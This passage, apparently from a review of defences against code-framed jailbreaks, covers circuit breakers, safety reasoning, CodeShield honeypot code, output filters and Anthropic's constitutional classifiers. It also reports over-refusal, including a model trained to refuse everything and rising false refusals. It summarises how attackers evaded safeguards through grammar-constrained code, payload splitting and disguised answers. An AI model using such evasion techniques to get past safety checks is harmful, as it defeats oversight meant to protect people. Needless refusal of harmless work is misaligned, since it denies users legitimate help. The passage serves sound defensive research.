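Ordinary safety training makes a model likely to begin its reply to a harmful request with a refusal. Circuit breakers are meant to stop the model from producing harmful text even after it has started. *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as pushing the internal states behind harmful replies into a randomised part of the model's internal space. Training also includes harmless text, for which the internal states should stay roughly the same.

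Suppose each state has only two numbers, and the garden assistant's state is (3, 4) as it starts to write about planting marigolds. After training, the same text might produce the state (−4, 3). The dot product of the two states is 3 × (−4) + 4 × 3 = 0, so they are at right angles. The later layers no longer receive the state from which they used to produce planting advice. The state for tulips barely changes, so the assistant can still discuss them.

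Circuit breakers could work well against code-framed prompts because they don't require the model to recognise the prompt as an attack. In the CodeAttack measurements described earlier, the model's internal signals of harm were low before the reply and moderate during it. Circuit breakers can act on these later signals.

The gap between 8% and 62% doesn't show that circuit breakers are inherently better than fine-tuning, because the training data differed too. The fine-tuning used 50 harmful goals, while the dataset that accompanies circuit breakers has 4,994 harmful requests on 48 topics.

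Circuit breakers can also make a model less capable. In tests by Yang and colleagues, circuit breakers lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 85.7% to 79.6% on maths word problems and from 69.7% to 63.0% on a broad test of knowledge. Their effect on safety varied by model. When harmful requests asked for the answer in JSON, a format for structured data, the success rate fell from 95% to 11% on Mistral 7B but rose from 7% to 28% on Llama 3.1 8B. A single classifier scored the replies, so judging errors may explain some of the rise, but a developer would still want to check for such a rise before releasing a model.

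Yang and colleagues propose training the model to reason about a request before answering. The model summarises what the user wants, checks it against a list of harmful categories, and then answers or refuses. On Llama 3.1 8B, none of 26 types of attack succeeded more than 5% of the time, and the two test scores fell by only 0.4 and 2.5 percentage points. But none of those attacks involved requesting a program's output, and other safety training for reasoning models has had mixed results against code-based attacks. On a DeepSeek model, SafePath more than halved CodeMimicry's success rate, but SafeChain raised it slightly, to 94%.

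Yang and colleagues also trained a model without the harmless examples. It resisted almost every attack, but it scored zero on both ability tests because it had learned to refuse everything. A low attack success rate therefore isn't enough to recommend a defence.

### Teaching safe behaviour in code

Zhang and colleagues showed that forcing a model to write valid Python can stop it from refusing. They suggest giving the model something safe to write instead. Their training method, CodeShield (2026), uses harmless code unrelated to the request, which they call honeypot code.

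The training data ranks a refusal in ordinary language above honeypot code, and honeypot code above the harmful program. The model therefore learns to refuse when it can and to write harmless honeypot code when it can't. Zhang and colleagues used 2,000 malicious requests with five pieces of honeypot code for each, plus 40,000 ordinary coding tasks to preserve the model's skills.

Safe responses are harder for an attacker to block when they vary. Under the same attack, GPT-5 often wrote `pass`, a Python statement that does nothing. This is safe, but an attacker who controls the grammar can forbid that statement. When Zhang and colleagues did so, the attack's success rate on one set of requests rose from 55% to 70%.

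They compared CodeShield with training that used the same malicious requests but taught only refusals in ordinary language. These are the average success rates of the grammar attack on two sets of requests for malicious software:

| Model | Original | Refusals only | CodeShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 83% | 77% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% | 46% | 6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 67% | 47% | 8% |

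In a further test, another model had ten rounds to rewrite the grammar so that it excluded whatever honeypot code had appeared, but the success rate still didn't exceed 13%. On ordinary programming problems, Llama 3 8B lost 6 to 7 percentage points. The other two models lost about 3 points on one set of problems and stayed level or improved on the other.

This is good evidence that safety training can work in code if it includes safe responses in code. It doesn't show that CodeShield would stop interpreter framing, where the model can still refuse and is often asked for prose. A similar method might work even better against interpreter framing, because the safe response can also be the correct one. For example, a developer could train the garden assistant to answer that `marigold_advice` prints `None`. The training would also need examples in which inventing a value is fine, such as the fruit-counting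 program described earlier, or the model might stop helping with unfinished code.

### Checking the reply

A check on the reply can ignore how the user phrased the request, even when the code framing has already worked on the model. If the garden assistant writes "plant them 25 centimetres apart in full sun", that is planting advice whether it answers a question or appears as a program's output.

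This works best when the restricted content is a known piece of text. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a filter that searched each reply for a fixed set of secret values. Nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks, some of which were framed as coding tasks, while every other defence in the study eventually failed. The filter only has to look for a short list of secrets, however the attacker phrases the request. The garden shop could protect its discount code this way. Exact matching still has the weaknesses of any word list, described earlier.

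A defence for open-ended output has to judge what the reply means. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) describes a defence in which the model judges its own replies. The defence first marks the user's message as data and adds a safety reminder. After replying, the model rereads its reply in a new context, without the prompt. If it finds the reply harmful, the software substitutes a refusal.

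On 300 HarmBench requests, the defence lowered the attack success rate from 34.0% to 9.7% on Qwen2.5 7B and from 21.7% to 4.0% on Llama 3.1 8B. Of the defences that acted only on the prompt, marking the message as data worked best, with attack success rates of 20.3% on Qwen and 7.0% on Llama.

These figures are for an attacker who tries once. When the attacker had ten tries and a second model wrote the prompts, the success rate on Qwen was 45.0% with the defence and 74.3% without it. Most of the increase came from repetition. An attacker that never saw the replies succeeded on 41 of a sample of 100 goals despite the defence.

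The models also refused more harmless requests. On 250 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as questions with alarming words, false refusals rose from 9.6% to 19.6% for Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% for Llama. None of these tests was specific to code.

A judge also has to recognise harm in the form the reply takes. When Liang and colleagues gave a version of Llama Guard both the prompt and the reply, CodeMimicry's average success rate fell only from 96% to 86%. Those replies were mostly working programs, which may be harder for such a classifier to judge than prose instructions. An output check might do better against BreakFun, whose replies are closer to ordinary text, but Rafiei Oskooei and Aktas tested only checks on the prompt.

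### Classifiers in commercial use

Anthropic protects some of its models with constitutional classifiers, safety classifiers trained on artificial examples generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. An earlier version had one classifier for the prompt and another that saw only the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two ways attackers got past it.

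One attack was payload splitting, which scattered the pieces of the request through harmless material such as the functions of a program. In the other, the attacker had the model disguise its answer, for example by using harmless-sounding names for chemicals, so that the reply seemed safe to anyone who hadn't seen the prompt. Output checks that ignore the prompt can therefore miss a disguised answer, although ignoring the prompt is also one of their strengths.

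These disguises also made the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a set of difficult science questions, but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that combined split requests with disguised answers.

Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and then evaluates the prompt and reply together while the model is still generating the reply. This takes more compute, so later versions work in stages. In the final version, a probe first checks the protected model's internal states for signs of harm, which takes almost no extra compute because the model has already computed them. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system averages the two scores with nearly equal weights.

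Anthropic paid people to attack each version. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions about weapons with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Version | Running cost, relative to the earlier version | Serious vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
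| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 28% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in cost is clear, but the improvement in robustness is less certain. At the first version's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about four serious vulnerabilities instead of one, but chance could explain a difference that small. The four versions also protected different models, and the questions and rewards changed between rounds. In about 1,700 hours of attacks on the final version, nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions. Experts working outside the reward programme did find such methods for the two-stage version without the probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

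In December 2025, Anthropic ran the final version on real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. It would have refused 0.05% of them, or one in 2,000. That figure includes any real attacks, so the rate of false alarms may be lower.

These classifiers cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they would not cover a program that got a model to write a phishing email. Few programmers have reason to mention those subjects, which probably helps keep false alarms rare. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI also checks requests in two stages, but that its first stage looks for a sensitive subject such as biology instead of signs of a jailbreak.

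### What false alarms cost programmers

A filter for interpreter framing in general would face a much harder problem, because attacks are rare and similar harmless requests are common. Suppose that 1 coding request in 10,000 is an attack, and that a filter catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. (The first figure is invented, since none of these studies measures how common such attacks are.) A million requests would include 100 attacks, of which the filter would catch 90. It would also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests. The share of flags that are real attacks is

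90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%,

or about 1 in 112.

Catching every attack would only improve this to 1 in 101. Reducing false alarms matters far more:

| False-alarm rate | Harmless requests flagged per million | Flags that are real attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 1 in 112 |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.05% | about 500 | 1 in 7 |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 1 in 2 |

The Gemma version of Adversarial Prompt Deconstruction had a false-alarm rate of 1% on harmless prompts. The two versions with no false alarms may not be any better in practice, because a small test can't distinguish a rate of zero from one of 0.1%.

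If the filter refused every request it flagged, it would turn away about 111 programmers for each attacker it stopped. Many of those programmers would be asking for ordinary help, such as tracing a bug or seeing what a half-written program would print once complete. A filter that flagged every request for a program's output would block almost all of these uses.

Sending flagged requests to a second check is less disruptive. Suppose the second check also catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless requests. It would flag 81 attacks and about 100 harmless requests, so nearly half of the requests it flagged would be attacks. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If one classifier flags a harmless program, another may well flag it too, so it helps to combine different kinds of check. Cunningham and colleagues found less overlap between the errors of their probe and a separate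 classifier than between the errors of two separate classifiers.

In a two-stage defence, the second stage can't stop an attack that the first stage misses. Bayoumi and colleagues found this with an early design that protected the model only when a classifier flagged the prompt as risky. The classifier passed 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and those 116 accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. They dropped the classifier and applied the defence to every prompt, which partly explains the false refusals. Anthropic's two-stage system instead has a first stage sensitive enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, and a second that clears the harmless requests the first has flagged.

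A developer can also count flags by account. If the 1% filter's errors are independent, a programmer who sends ten harmless requests has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of being flagged three or more times, while an attacker who makes ten attempts almost certainly will be. But real errors tend to cluster. Someone who maintains a plant nursery's database might mention marigolds in every request, and a count of flags alone would make them look much like an attacker.
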